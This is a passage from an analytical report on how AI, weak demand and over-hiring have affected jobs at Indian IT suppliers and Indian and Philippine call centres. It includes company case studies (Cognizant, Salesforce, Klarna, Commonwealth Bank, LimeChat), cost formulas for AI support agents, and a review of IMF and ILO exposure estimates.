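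The staffing firm Xpheno, by contrast, found that headcount at major Indian IT companies had fallen 3% in 2026 because departures outnumbered hires, the Malayalam-language newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) reported in October. Across the five largest firms, a 3% fall would mean about 46,000 fewer people, which their own reports rule out. Xpheno's figure covers staff in IT and engineering roles, so a different mix of companies or occupations may explain the gap. Sharma also gave Business Standard a figure of 3% for the decline in IT hiring, which can fall while headcount rises.

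Semafor's *India’s IT sector downsizes amid AI disruption* (2026), summarising a Financial Times report, says several large employers had cut headcount by as much as 6% during the year. The 6% figure is the largest cut among those employers, so it is a poor guide to the industry as a whole.

Layoff counts leave out hiring. The Star reported in April 2026 that TeamLease Digital had counted nearly 40,000 layoffs across India's technology sector in about a year. In December, Business Today's *Tech layoffs in India in 2026* (2026) put the number of jobs cut or at risk that year at more than 18,000, including those at multinationals such as Oracle and Amazon. Even the larger count is less than 1% of the industry's workforce. The people affected may still struggle because they often lack the skills companies now want.

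### Project Leap at Cognizant

Cognizant is an American company, but most of its employees are in India and it competes with the five Indian firms. In its first-quarter results, Cognizant (2026) announced Project Leap, a restructuring programme meant to make its workforce "properly sized, AI-enabled" and suitably skilled. The company expected the programme to cost $230 million to $320 million, including $200 million to $270 million for severance and other personnel costs, and to save $200 million to $300 million in 2026.

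Cognizant did not say how many jobs it would cut, and press estimates vary widely. CRN's *Cognizant Sets Aside $270 Million For Layoffs In ‘Project Leap’* cites a report by the Indian business site Moneycontrol of up to 15,000 cuts, mostly in India. Free Press Journal's *Cognizant To Cut 4,000 Jobs, Launches 'Project Leap' Amid AI Shift* cites an estimate of about 4,000 from Mint, an Indian newspaper. Das (2026), in *Cognizant plans AI-led restructuring, to spend up to $320 million*, cites an industry rule of thumb of $100 million in severance for every 10,000 employees laid off, which would imply 20,000 to 27,000 layoffs.

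Much of the disagreement is about where the dismissed employees work. If the company spent the whole personnel budget on 4,000 people, each would cost $50,000 to $67,500, which is believable for experienced Americans but not for most staff in Chennai. With 15,000 people, the cost would be $13,000 to $18,000 each. The company told Das that the redundancies would fall across all regions, so they will probably include both expensive and cheap departures, and the number cannot be determined from the budget alone.

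The effect on Cognizant's total headcount was small at first. It had 357,600 employees at the end of March 2026. Its second-quarter results reported 356,700 at the end of June, 900 fewer but still 12,900 more than a year before (Cognizant, 2026). By then it had spent $56 million on employee separations. It had also bought Astreya, an IT services company, on June 22, so if the June count includes Astreya's staff, Cognizant's existing workforce shrank by more than 900. Cognizant was also planning to hire more than 20,000 freshers in 2026. Even if dismissals reached the largest estimate, its workforce might therefore stay about the same size but become younger and cheaper to employ.

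### What clients now pay for

Clients used to pay mostly for hours worked, but they increasingly pay for results. Tuoi Tre News' *AI reshapes India's IT services sector contracts* (2026), a Reuters story from August, describes several outcome-based contracts. Suppose, using invented prices, that a client pays $12 an hour for a clerk who processes ten invoices an hour, or $1.20 per invoice. An AI tool then lets the clerk process 20 an hour, so the same number of invoices needs half as many clerks. Under hourly billing, the client's cost drops to 60 cents per invoice and the supplier loses half its revenue. If the contract pays $1.20 per invoice instead, the supplier's revenue stays the same and it keeps the savings on labour.

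Some new contracts split AI-related savings between supplier and client. Cognizant's February 2026 deal with the German truck maker Daimler Truck does this, according to unnamed people familiar with the terms. HCLTech accepted more risk in a June 2025 agreement to manage cloud computing for E.ON, a German utility. Two unnamed people familiar with the agreement said HCLTech would receive no payment for the first year, and that later payments would depend on efficiency gains and other business results. Neither client confirmed the terms.

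Krithivasan said about 80% of contracts in TCS's segment for finance, human resources and other business services are now tied to performance measures. A person with knowledge of the matter said this share had doubled since late 2023. But the figure covers only one part of TCS, and clients already commonly paid back-office outsourcers per invoice or claim before generative AI.

Cognizant's company-wide figures changed more slowly. Fixed-price and transaction-based work brought in nearly 58% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up a little over five percentage points in four years, according to Gandharv (2026), in *Cognizant Q3 Earnings*. Under a fixed price, unlike an outcome-based one, the client may owe the money even if the software disappoints, but under both the supplier profits from using fewer people. Yang (2026), in *Cognizant Earnings*, an analysis for the investment research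 company Morningstar, considers Cognizant ahead of its peers in this change, so hourly billing probably remains more common at other suppliers.

Clients are also asking for discounts. Sandeep Kalra, chief executive of the mid-sized supplier Persistent Systems, said clients wanted the same work done faster and for 25% to 30% less. The effect on staffing depends on the supplier's costs. For example, a $10 million contract might have $6 million in staff costs, $1.6 million in other costs and $2.4 million in profit. These figures are invented, but the 24% margin is the same as TCS reported for July to September 2026 (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures*). If the price falls by 25%, the supplier can keep that margin only by cutting staff costs by 32%, to $4.1 million. If the price falls by 30%, the cut has to be 38%. To keep staff costs at $6 million,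 the supplier would have to find 46% to 61% more work.

A supplier can also cut its wage bill by hiring lower-paid staff, which may be why companies are dismissing mid-career engineers and hiring freshers at the same time. The GPT-3 customer-support study found the largest gains among novices. If coding tools have a similar effect, a beginner with AI could take over some of the work of an engineer who costs several times as much. There is no public data from these firms to test this idea.

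Discounts reduce a supplier's revenue gradually because they mostly apply when contracts are renewed. If a quarter of contracts were renewed each year at 27.5% less, the supplier would lose about 7% of its revenue annually and need new work to keep its revenue level. Executives said uncertainty about AI is making contracts shorter, so clients can renegotiate prices more often.

Suppliers lose some work entirely because clients use AI to do it themselves. Jimit Arora, who leads the research firm Everest Group, called it "a desperate market for the service providers". The big firms have so far protected their profits. Infosys kept its margin at 21% in the latest quarter, and Dhruvaraj attributes the industry's steady margins partly to productivity gains from AI. The steady margins suggest that suppliers are keeping some of the savings or cutting other costs.

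### Why smaller suppliers gained

Revenue grew by 16% at Persistent and by a third at Coforge, both mid-sized firms, in April to June 2026. Both had by then reported double-digit growth for at least eight quarters in a row. Revenue at the larger TCS, Infosys, Wipro and HCLTech grew by only 1% to 3% in the same quarter.

One reason is that the size of a supplier's workforce matters less to clients when a small team with AI tools can deliver a big project. Kalra said AI had helped Persistent win larger deals than before. Gandharv describes a Cognizant project in which seven people used Devin, an AI agent for software engineering, to convert old code for the American company Odyssey Logistics. According to Cognizant, Odyssey's net costs were 37% lower than with the conventional approach.

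Smaller suppliers have also adapted faster. Phil Fersht, chief executive of the analyst firm HFS Research, said many clients want quick pilot projects, and that mid-sized firms win them by sending senior people promptly and pricing flexibly. Discounts also put little of their existing revenue at risk, whereas a large supplier that offers a new client 30% off may have to give its existing clients the same discount.

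Some of the growth may have come from acquisitions, which add revenue without creating demand. Coforge, for example, agreed in December 2025 to buy Encora, an American software engineering company. Large suppliers also keep one advantage, because few smaller firms could afford a deal like HCLTech's with E.ON, which involves a year of work before the first payment.

### Indian call centres and back offices

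Separate figures for call centres and back offices are scarce, because the large suppliers include those workers in their total headcount. In 2025 TeamLease Digital released numbers for business process management (BPM), the segment that covers both kinds of work and employs about 1.65 million people. The segment added a net 177,000 workers in 2021–22 and 130,000 in 2022–23, but fewer than 17,000 in each of the next two years, or about 1% a year.

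The Philippine industry added about 130,000 jobs in 2023 and 120,000 in 2024, when companies in both countries could buy much the same AI tools. AI alone therefore probably does not explain India's abrupt slowdown in those years, though Indian centres may have done more of the routine data work that is easiest to automate. Some clients may also have moved their calls to Manila or their accounts to their own offices in India.

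Automation of back-office work has advanced since then. Cognizant now offers AI agents that process routine health insurance claims on its own software and pass unusual cases to human reviewers, Gandharv reports. It plans similar agents for mortgage operations and drug safety, starting with tasks that have structured inputs, large volumes and easily checked results. It also sells retailers an AI contact-centre product built with Google. Outsourcing companies are selling systems that compete with their own employees, partly because clients could otherwise buy them elsewhere.

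### Rival explanations for weak hiring

Over-hiring during the pandemic explains the earliest losses. TCS added more than 100,000 employees in FY22. Ashish Singh, founder of the recruitment firm HireMaven, told The Star that companies doubled or tripled some salaries to hire and keep staff, but then got fewer projects than expected. In FY24, the combined headcount of TCS, Infosys and Wipro fell by nearly 64,000, about nine times the five firms' combined drop in FY26. AI is a poor explanation for the FY24 fall, the largest of the decade, because coding tools were much weaker then.

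Over-hiring is a less convincing explanation for 2026. If 13% of staff resign each year, a company that replaces nobody loses about a third of its workforce in three years, so suppliers had time to eliminate the surplus without dismissals. The surplus could have lasted longer among experienced employees, who tend to resign less often, and TCS did concentrate its cuts on them.

Weak American demand has lasted longer. Yang lowered a forecast of Cognizant's growth because clients were uncertain about optional IT spending, and Cognizant cut the top of its own 2026 forecast from 6.5% to 5.5% in July and to 4.4% in October. Tariffs could weaken demand further. Although they apply to goods and not to software services, a manufacturer or retailer that pays more for imports may postpone a new computer system.

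Cognizant's sales by industry fit this explanation. In the second quarter of 2026, after adjusting for exchange rates, its revenue from financial companies rose 11.7%, while its products and resources segment, which includes manufacturers and retailers, grew 0.7%. Excluding resale of other companies' products, revenue would have grown about 9% in financial services and fallen slightly in products and resources. Banks are enthusiastic users of AI, so if cheaper AI-assisted work were the main thing holding revenue down, revenue from banks should have been among the first to weaken.

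American employment data are harder to interpret. Kumar's *US IT Jobs Fall To Lowest Level Since 2015* reports that IT employment in the United States fell to 2.74 million in September 2026, the lowest since 2015 and 120,000 below the year before. Clients are therefore unlikely to be replacing Indian engineers with large numbers of Americans, but either weak demand or AI could have reduced employment in both countries. Tougher visa rules complicate the comparison, because Indian suppliers have had to use more local subcontractors in the United States, who do not count as employees.

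Some work has moved to GCCs, multinationals' own offices in India. If an American bank ends a contract with Infosys and hires its own engineers in Hyderabad, Infosys needs fewer people but India loses no jobs. Nasscom and the consultancy Zinnov counted 1.9 million GCC employees in FY24 and expected 2.5 to 2.8 million by 2030, an average increase of 100,000 to 150,000 a year. That is close to the 135,000 jobs the whole industry added in FY26. If the forecast is roughly right, GCCs provide most of India's net new technology jobs, and suppliers as a group have barely grown. However, Nasscom and Zinnov have an interest in the growth of GCCs, and some new GCC work never belonged to a supplier.

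AI is the explanation most consistent with the discounts and the kinds of jobs disappearing. Sharma told Business Standard that roles in AI, cloud computing, cybersecurity and specialised engineering were growing at about 16% a year even as IT hiring fell overall. General weakness in demand should have affected testers and cloud engineers more evenly. But some claims about AI's effect are exaggerated, judging by the companies' results. Singh told The Star that one person with AI could now do the coding work of ten. If that were typical, prices should have fallen by far more than 30%, or revenue per worker should have risen sharply. Cognizant says more than half of its software development is AI-assisted, yet its revenue per employee, excluding trainees, rose by just over 3%.

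Revenue per employee understates productivity when prices are falling, so the effects of AI are hard to tell apart from those of weak demand. A supplier's revenue grows by about 1% whether it does 9% more work at prices 7% lower or 1% more work at the old prices. The large suppliers' recent results could fit either case. Revenue in July to September 2026 grew by 2.3% on the previous quarter at HCLTech, 1.2% at Infosys and 0.5% at TCS, and was flat at Wipro, according to EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026).

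The most plausible account is that over-hiring caused the large job losses of FY24, weak demand kept hiring low afterwards, and AI has added to the pressure since about 2025, mostly through prices. How much each contributed is unknown. Sharma told The Star that the current correction is "structural – not cyclical", but also listed slower discretionary spending, which is cyclical, among its causes. *Mass Hiring in the IT Sector a Thing of Past* (Sangeetha G, 2026) reports that the rating agency Crisil expects revenue growth and net hiring to stay muted this financial year and next.

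Suppliers have records that would help show whether AI or weak demand caused the job cuts. They know how many hours similar projects took before and after their engineers adopted AI tools, how many requests each client sent, and what the client paid for them. AI would be the likelier cause if hours per request fell while the number of requests held steady, and weak demand would be likelier if requests fell but hours per request did not. The share of staff assigned to paying projects would show whether suppliers still had surplus staff from the pandemic.

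Testing the GCC explanation requires following people from one employer to the next. India's provident fund, the compulsory retirement scheme for formal employees, gives each member an account number that they keep when they change jobs. With anonymised records, researchers could count how many of the people who left TCS in 2025 soon joined a multinational's Indian office, how many joined a smaller supplier, and how many stopped receiving contributions.

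## Client companies that replaced support staff with AI

When a client automates its own customer service, its supplier in Manila or Bengaluru may see only a smaller contract. The client knows the reason, and several companies have said publicly what they automated and how many people they needed afterward. Most of these figures come from chief executives who had an incentive to impress investors or sell AI.

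### When trying AI first saves money

A company that puts an AI agent in front of its human staff pays for the AI on every request, and pays for a person as well whenever the AI fails. If an AI attempt costs *a* and succeeds with probability *r*, and a human contact costs *h*, the average request costs

*a* + (1 − *r*)*h*

Sending every request to a person costs *h*, so trying AI first saves money only when *a* is less than *r* × *h*.

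Suppose an AI attempt to resolve a customer contact costs $1 and succeeds 60% of the time, and staff handle the rest. If staff cost $4 per contact, the company's average cost falls to $2.60. If it pays $1.50 per contact offshore, the average rises to $1.60, because each dollar spent on AI saves only 90 cents of human work. A company with call centres in both Ohio and Manila therefore has reason to automate the Ohio calls first.

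The human cost at which AI starts to pay is *a* ÷ *r*, or $1.67 in this example. Cheaper or more reliable AI lowers it enough to bring the offshore work within reach (all the numbers are invented):

| AI attempt | Success rate | Average cost if *h* = $4 | Average cost if *h* = $1.50 | AI pays if *h* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 60% | $2.60 | $1.60 | $1.67 |
| $0.50 | 60% | $2.10 | $1.10 | $0.83 |
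| $1.00 | 80% | $1.80 | $1.30 | $1.25 |

The formula assumes that a human contact costs the same after a failed AI attempt as it would have without one. It may cost less if the AI has already identified the customer and the problem, or more if the customer arrives angry and has to explain everything again. If each failure in the original example added $1 to the human contact, the averages would be $3.00 and $2.00. The formula also treats all requests alike. AI agents tend to succeed with short, simple requests, which already cost less than average, so the real saving is usually smaller than *r* × *h*. The formula also leaves out the cost of setting up the system.

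### Salesforce

Salesforce, an American company that sells customer-management software, made the best-known cut to support staff. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in an interview reported in September 2025 that it had gone from 9,000 support workers to about 5,000 because "I need less heads". Salesforce had put its AI agent product, Agentforce, on its help website early that year. By the time of the interview, Agentforce had handled about 1.5 million customer conversations and human staff had handled about as many, according to ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support*.

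Salesforce did not cut all 4,000 jobs through layoffs. TechRadar's *Salesforce CEO says it cut 4,000 support jobs* reports the company's statement that it was handling fewer support cases and no longer needed to fill support engineer jobs that became vacant. Salesforce said in a 2026 article that it had also moved hundreds of support engineers to other parts of the business. It has not said how many of the people in the remaining 3,000-plus jobs resigned and how many it dismissed.

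It is also unclear how many of the jobs were in India or the Philippines. The 9,000 people worked around the world, according to VCPost's *Salesforce Workforce Shrinks as Marc Benioff Credits AI for Handling Support Calls* (2025). At least some were in India, since Ankita Piludaria, an engineer in Salesforce's article, moved from technical support to a team there that persuades customers to renew their contracts.

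Salesforce reported that after a year Agentforce had handled 2.6 million conversations and was resolving 63% of the questions it received, with satisfaction scores close to those of human staff. If it was already resolving 63% when Benioff spoke, it was resolving 32% of all customers' questions, or 39% if the human half of the conversations included those the AI had passed on. Support staff had fallen by 44%, more than the AI's share of questions resolved. The decline in cases may explain the difference, or the remaining staff may have been working faster.

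Salesforce has stood by the decision. In June 2026 it agreed to buy Fin, a competing seller of AI support agents formerly called Intercom, for about $3.6 billion (Salesforce, 2026). Days earlier it had laid off more employees, this time including people on the Agentforce team, according to *Salesforce lays off more employees in new round of cuts* (Sunil, 2026). Salesforce says it is adding thousands of jobs in sales and professional services.

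Calimag (2026), in *Salesforce says AI will reshape PH BPO jobs*, reported in September that Paul Carvouni, the head of Salesforce's Southeast Asian business, expects Philippine outsourcing to be "reimagined" in a similar way, with AI doing the repetitive work and people the more complex tasks. But the engineers Salesforce redeployed were its own employees and knew its products, so it had other jobs to offer them and a reason to keep them. A client company has no obligation to offer other jobs to its supplier's employees.

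### Klarna

In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, announced that an assistant built on OpenAI's technology had handled 2.3 million customer service chats in its first month, two-thirds of the total, and was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. Customers finished in under two minutes instead of 11, and repeat enquiries fell by 25%, according to the announcement carried in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*.

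By May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, regretted some of this. He said the company had given too much weight to cost, and that "what you end up having is lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). Klarna kept the AI assistant and its policy of not replacing employees who left, making an exception only for freelance customer-service workers, though news reports often describe this as a return to human staff.

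The jobs at risk were mostly at outsourcing firms. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reported that Klarna was testing a system in which people log in from home and work when they like, as Uber drivers do, and that Siemiatkowski hoped it would eventually replace the few thousand people Klarna used through contractors. Those workers could therefore lose their jobs to AI or to the people Klarna was hiring to correct its mistake. Klarna has not said which countries the contractors' workers are in. CX Foundation (2026) reported that by February 2026 Klarna was recruiting some of its most enthusiastic customers for part-time support work. Siemiatkowski planned for AI to provide basic service and for people to provide a "VIP" version.

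In November 2025, Siemiatkowski said Klarna's AI assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time staff and had saved $60 million, although an analyst at the research firm Forrester thought the company had "overpivoted" to AI (CX Dive, 2025). By August 2026 the assistant was doing the work of 1,000 staff, a figure that *Klarna Had a Good Quarter. So Why Did the Stock Fall?*, on the investing site Female Invest, attributes to the company.

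Klarna's accounts do not show a fall in its spending on service. Klarna (2025) reported that its costs for customer service and operations rose to $53 million in the third quarter of 2025, from $44 million a year earlier. Klarna's *Q2 2026 Earnings Release* (2026) shows another rise in the second quarter of 2026, to $58 million from $51 million.

Purchases through Klarna also rose, by 18% in the year to that quarter, and active customers by 8%. Cost per active customer rose slightly, from about 46 to 48 cents for the quarter, while cost per $1,000 of purchases fell from $1.64 to $1.58. Service costs have therefore grown roughly in line with the business. The $60 million must be an estimate of what Klarna would otherwise have spent. It may be right, since the assistant was already running in all the quarters compared here and the cost line includes operations other than support, but it cannot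 be confirmed from the published accounts.

### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles, including 45 it planned to replace with a voice bot on its customer enquiries line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week, People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles* reports. The union's members said calls were rising. Managers were offering overtime and had put team leaders on the phones, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*. The bank withdrew its cuts within weeks.

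The bank's figure of 2,000 calls a week was too small to justify cutting 45 jobs, since it comes to about nine calls per person per working day. If a worker can take 40 calls a day, a modest assumption for simple enquiries, the bot had removed the work of about ten people. The bank may have expected the bot to improve, or other changes to reduce calls.

The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank confirmed to Information Age that it had been wrong to decide it no longer needed the 45 jobs. It apologised and let the staff keep their roles, move to other ones or leave with a payment.

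The jobs were in Australia, where having a person handle customer calls is expensive and automation can save the most money. The staff also had a union and access to a tribunal. If a supplier in Manila had handled the calls, the bank could have ordered fewer workers from the next month, and might have noticed its mistake only when customers complained about the wait. The Australian staff also face competition from abroad, as the Finance Sector Union was collecting cases of jobs lost to offshoring for the same dispute. The reversal covered only the 45 roles, and it is unclear whether the bank has since reduced the team by leaving vacancies unfilled.

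### LimeChat and its Indian clients

LimeChat, a start-up in Bengaluru, sells AI agents to Indian companies that serve Indian customers. These companies pay some of the lowest wages for support work, so they should be among the last to gain from AI. LimeChat's co-founder Nikhil Gupta told Reuters, in an October 2025 report carried by BusinessWorld, that its agents handled 70% of complaints for its clients and had helped automate 5,000 jobs across India. LimeChat says a client needs 80% fewer workers to deal with 10,000 queries a month. For 100,000 rupees a month (about $1,130), roughly the cost of three customer-service workers, its service is supposed to replace at least 15.

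These claims are hard to fit together. If 15 jobs are 80% of a team that handles 10,000 queries, the team had about 19 people, and each dealt with only about 25 queries a working day. One Philippine worker quoted earlier takes 30 calls before lunch. A client whose staff worked nearly that fast would have fewer jobs to cut. LimeChat's 2024 sales of $1.5 million would cover about 110 such fees for a full year, or about 1,700 jobs at 15 per fee. For the total to have reached 5,000 by the following August, sales must have grown very fast, or each fee must have covered the work of far more than 15 people, or the count must include people whom growing clients would otherwise have hired.

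Mamaearth, a personal-care brand, may be using AI instead of hiring more support staff, without cutting existing jobs. An executive at its parent company told Reuters that a chatbot appealed mainly because it could keep up with growth in a way a support team could not.

Other Indian employers did cut jobs. The Media Ant, an advertising agency in Bengaluru, replaced a six-person call centre with an AI voice agent called Neha, and 15 salespeople with bots that find and email potential customers. Megha S., who earned $10,000 a year at a software company in the same city, was laid off as the company brought in AI to review the quality of sales calls. Ivan Peregrina lost his job in the Philippines in a similar way.

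Gupta planned for LimeChat's bots to handle 90% to 95% of complaints within a year, up from 70%. By May 2026 LimeChat was advertising more than 300 client brands and over 10 million conversations a month. Its website featured three clients with automation rates of 80%, 84% and 90%, but gave no average. Of the three, only Kapiva, which sells traditional Indian health products, had reached Gupta's target range, at 90%.

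The Reuters reporters tried several of the bots and found that they answered most ordinary shopping questions well. But when the reporters asked the bot for Knya, a medical clothing brand, to support its claim that a million medical professionals trusted its products, it replied that it did not have enough information.

The jobs that LimeChat automates serve Indian shoppers and bring in no export income. They still matter to the export industry because foreign clients pay more for the same work, so a system that costs less than Indian staff serving domestic customers would also cost less than Indian staff serving foreign clients. That holds only if the system handles the foreign clients' requests as successfully, and a dispute over an American insurance claim is harder to resolve than a question about a late parcel.

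### What AI agents and offshore workers cost

A foreign client pays about $10 to $15 an hour for a call-centre worker in India, including training, offices and the cost of replacing people who leave, according to Outsource Accelerator's *Voice AI is dismantling India’s $40Bn outsourcing empire*. The article is a weak source because it comes from a marketplace for outsourcing services and repeats a claim that AI has solved practically all routine support, which the results at Salesforce contradict. Its hourly rates are more believable. At ten contacts an hour, they come to $1.00 to $1.50 per contact. At the same speed, the average American wage that Rogelberg gives is about $1.65 per contact, excluding benefits, supervisors and offices.

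Klarna's estimated savings of $60 million for the work of 853 people come to about $40,000 per person a year over the 21 months from the assistant's launch. At the same rates, a full-time worker in India would cost a client $20,000 to $30,000 a year. So either the assistant mainly replaced people in more expensive countries, as the formula predicts, or Klarna's estimate is too high.

Sellers of AI agents charge in several ways, and the method affects which human jobs are worth automating. Salesforce launched Agentforce in 2024 at a list price of $2 per conversation, whether or not the AI solved the problem, and has since added other pricing plans. Intercom launched Fin in 2023 at 99 cents per resolved conversation. When a client pays a price *p* only for successes, as in some of the outcome-based contracts that Indian suppliers now sign, the average request costs

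*rp* + (1 − *r*)*h*

This is less than *h* whenever *p* is less than *h*, no matter how often the AI fails. The seller now bears the cost of failed attempts, but the client still has to deal with annoyed customers.

The table shows how much a human contact has to cost before each kind of AI agent saves money:

| AI agent | Price | Success rate | AI pays if a human contact costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
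| Agentforce, 2024 list price | $2 per conversation | 63% | $3.17 |
| Fin, 2023 list price | $0.99 per resolution | any | $0.99 |
| Voice agent (invented figures) | $0.60 for a six-minute call | 60% | $1.00 |
| LimeChat | about $0.11 per query | 70% | $0.16 |

The LimeChat row assumes that the monthly fee covers 10,000 queries, though the company has not said so. Agentforce costs more per contact than a worker in India at $1.50, but less than many American workers. Fin is already cheaper than most Indian workers for the requests it can resolve.

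Prices in India have since fallen. Haptik, a LimeChat competitor owned by the conglomerate Reliance, advertised an AI "full-time employee" for 10,000 rupees, or about $120. In July 2026 WhatsApp began offering Indian businesses a free AI agent that answers customers' questions and recommends products (Ghosh, 2026, *Whatsapp Launches Free AI Agent For Businesses*). WhatsApp's owner, Meta, can afford to give the agent away because it earns money from businesses that advertise and send messages on its apps. Under the formula, trying AI first is worthwhile at any wage if the attempt is free, as long as it sometimes succeeds and its failures do no harm.

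### How often AI agents succeed

The reported success rates, from 63% at Salesforce to 90% at Kapiva, all come from companies that sell or promote the technology, and they do not all measure the same thing. A bot can "handle" or "automate" a conversation without solving the problem, and a system may count a request as resolved when the customer gives up and closes the window. A better measure is the share of customers who do not contact the company again about the same problem, through any channel, within a week or two. Klarna's 25% fall in repeat enquiries is the closest to this, but it dates from the assistant's first month.

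The rates also depend on what customers ask. A shop whose customers mostly ask where their orders are can automate more than a bank can. In Salesforce's survey *AI Expected to Resolve 50% of Service Cases in India by 2027* (2025), 300 service staff and managers in India expected AI to resolve half of all cases there by 2027. The survey did not measure how many cases AI resolved.

Philippine contact centres were still growing through 2025, which may seem surprising if AI agents resolve most simple requests for less than an offshore worker costs. But list prices leave out much of the expense, because the client also has to connect the AI to its billing and refund systems, check its answers and pay for its mistakes. Outsourcing contracts often run for several years, which may delay a switch. The requests that still reach Philippine workers may also be the harder ones, because simpler software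 took over tasks such as password resets long ago. The sociologist Benjamin Shestakofsky told Rogelberg that even if AI learned to handle complex problems, some companies would keep offering human service so that customers felt noticed, which is similar to Klarna's plan for VIP support.

In March 2025 the research firm Gartner predicted that by 2029 AI agents would resolve 80% of common customer service issues without human help and cut operating costs by 30%. But in June 2025 it predicted that by 2027 half of the organisations that expected to reduce their service workforce significantly would abandon those plans. In January 2026 it forecast that by 2030 generative AI would cost more than $3 per resolution, which is more than many offshore workers cost. Gartner reasoned that data centres are becoming more expensive, AI companies will stop selling below cost, and harder requests use more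 computing.

If both forecasts came true and AI resolved 80% of requests at $3 per resolution, each attempt would cost $2.40. By trying AI first, a company that pays $4 for a human contact would spend $3.20 per request, and one that pays $1.50 would spend $2.70, so the offshore jobs would be safer than they are at today's prices. The free agent on WhatsApp is evidence against the cost forecast, at least for simple text questions. The forecast is more plausible for long phone calls in which the AI must look up accounts and reason through several steps.

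## Job forecasts and exposure estimates, and how they have fared

An exposure estimate counts the people whose occupations contain many tasks that AI could do or help with. A job forecast predicts how many jobs will exist or disappear by a particular date. News reports often confuse the two. BusinessWorld's *PHL topped ASEAN in GenAI vulnerability* (2026), for example, introduces an estimate of 12.7 million exposed Philippine jobs as a measure of "jobs at risk".

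To turn exposure into a forecast, an economist has to add several assumptions:

jobs lost = exposed jobs × share of employers that adopt AI × share of their work that AI takes over − jobs from new demand

If half of the Philippines' contact-centre and business-process employers adopted AI agents that took over 30% of their work, the segment would lose about 250,000 of its 1.68 million jobs, before counting any new demand. If three-quarters adopted them and the agents took over 40% of the work, the loss would be about 500,000. These percentages are invented, since exposure scores don't provide adoption rates or the share of work that AI would take over.

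### How the IMF paper scores occupations

Cucio and Hennig, whose IMF paper appears earlier for its account of displacement, did not score Philippine jobs themselves. They took exposure scores that Felten, Raj and Seamans published in 2021 for 774 American occupations. Those researchers began with ten applications of AI, including reading comprehension, translation, speech recognition, image recognition and strategy games. People in an online survey rated how relevant each application was to each human ability, such as understanding speech. The exposure of ability *j* is the sum of its ten ratings:

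*A*ⱼ = *x*₁ⱼ + *x*₂ⱼ + … + *x*₁₀ⱼ

An occupation's score is the average exposure of the abilities it uses, weighted by how much the job depends on each. The weights come from O*NET, a US government database of what each job requires. Suppose that understanding speech scores 6 and manual dexterity scores 1. A call-centre job that gives speech three times the weight of dexterity scores (3 × 6 + 1 × 1) ÷ 4 = 4.75. A bricklayer's job with the weights reversed scores 2.25. (Real occupations use many more abilities, and these numbers are invented.)

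The exposure score doesn't show whether AI would help the worker or take the job. Pizzinelli and colleagues at the IMF developed a separate complementarity score to estimate which is more likely. It combines six features of an occupation: communication, responsibility, physical conditions, how serious mistakes are, how routine the work is, and the skill it needs. Teachers and lawyers score high on both measures. Customer service representatives and secretaries have high exposure but low complementarity, so under this method they count as easier to replace.

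Cucio and Hennig then matched both scores to the Philippine labour force survey of October 2022, which has 183,602 observations, about 80,000 of them for people in work. They count an occupation as highly exposed if its exposure score is above the median, and as highly complementary if its complementarity score is above the median. 36% of Filipino workers are in highly exposed occupations. Of those, 61% are in occupations where AI is more likely to support them. The rest, 14% of the workforce, are highly exposed with low complementarity.

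Outsourcing has a larger share of its jobs in that last group than any other service industry, because 73% of its workers are contact-centre information clerks. But the industry employs only about 3% of Filipino workers, so even if all its workers were exposed with low complementarity, they would make up about a fifth of the 14%. The rest include accountants, secretaries and the many bookkeeping clerks who work for the government.

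The result depends heavily on how finely jobs are classified. When Cucio and Hennig repeated the analysis using 43 broad occupational groups instead of 436 narrow ones, total exposure barely changed, at 37%, but the share with low complementarity rose from 14% to 27% because broad groups combine very different jobs. A cross-country comparison that uses broad groups could therefore nearly double the number of Filipinos who appear to be at risk.

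Cucio and Hennig also assume that a job involves the same tasks in Manila as in the United States. They cite evidence that some occupations in developing countries involve more routine work, which would make their estimates too low. They also warn that the survey covers a single point in time, so it leaves out how workers retrain and new jobs appear.

### The ILO's 12.7 million

The International Labour Organization estimated in early 2026 that 27.2% of Philippine employment, or 12.7 million jobs, is exposed to generative AI. Only 3.6% of employment is in the highest exposure category. About 40% of women's jobs are exposed, twice the share of men's. The share is also about 40% in Metro Manila, where much of the outsourcing industry is.

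In *Generative AI and Jobs* (2025), the ILO used a different index, by Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, which scores individual tasks rather than abilities. They based the scores on Polish occupational data, a survey of workers and expert reviews, and used an AI model to predict scores for further tasks. The ILO's follow-up, *Generative AI and labour markets in ASEAN* (July 2026), sorts occupations into six categories and counts the top four, from low to high exposure, in its headline total. That total is 28.1% for the Philippines, second in Southeast Asia to Singapore's 42.2%.

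The ILO's highest exposure category covers about 1.7 million Filipinos, almost exactly the size of the contact-centre workforce, but the two groups are mostly different people. The July brief lists general office clerks, typists, data-entry clerks and payroll clerks among the clerical occupations in that category, but not contact-centre information clerks. Software developers are also one category lower. In April, BusinessWorld reported that 93.7% of Philippine clerical jobs had some exposure and 37.8% were in the top category.

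The ILO's 3.6% is therefore a poor measure of the risk to outsourcing. Cucio and Hennig put call-centre workers in the group that AI could most easily displace, while the ILO puts most of them below its top exposure level. The two methods measure different things, and no one has shown that either predicts which workers lose their jobs.

The ILO says that exposure measures whether AI could technically automate or assist with tasks, and that the outcome depends on whether employers adopt it and how they reorganise work. Its estimates do not account for poor internet access or other gaps in infrastructure, which could keep AI out of some exposed jobs. This limitation matters less for call centre workers than for clerks in provincial offices, because call centres already have the connections and computers they need.

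### What has happened to exposed workers

Economists at the University of the Philippines compared occupations in 2019 and 2024 to see whether the more exposed ones had fared worse. They matched American task descriptions to Philippine occupations by similarity of meaning, then checked the matches by hand. In its simplest form, their method estimates

change in outcome = *a* + *b* × exposure + error

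where *b* measures how much more an outcome changed in an occupation with higher exposure.

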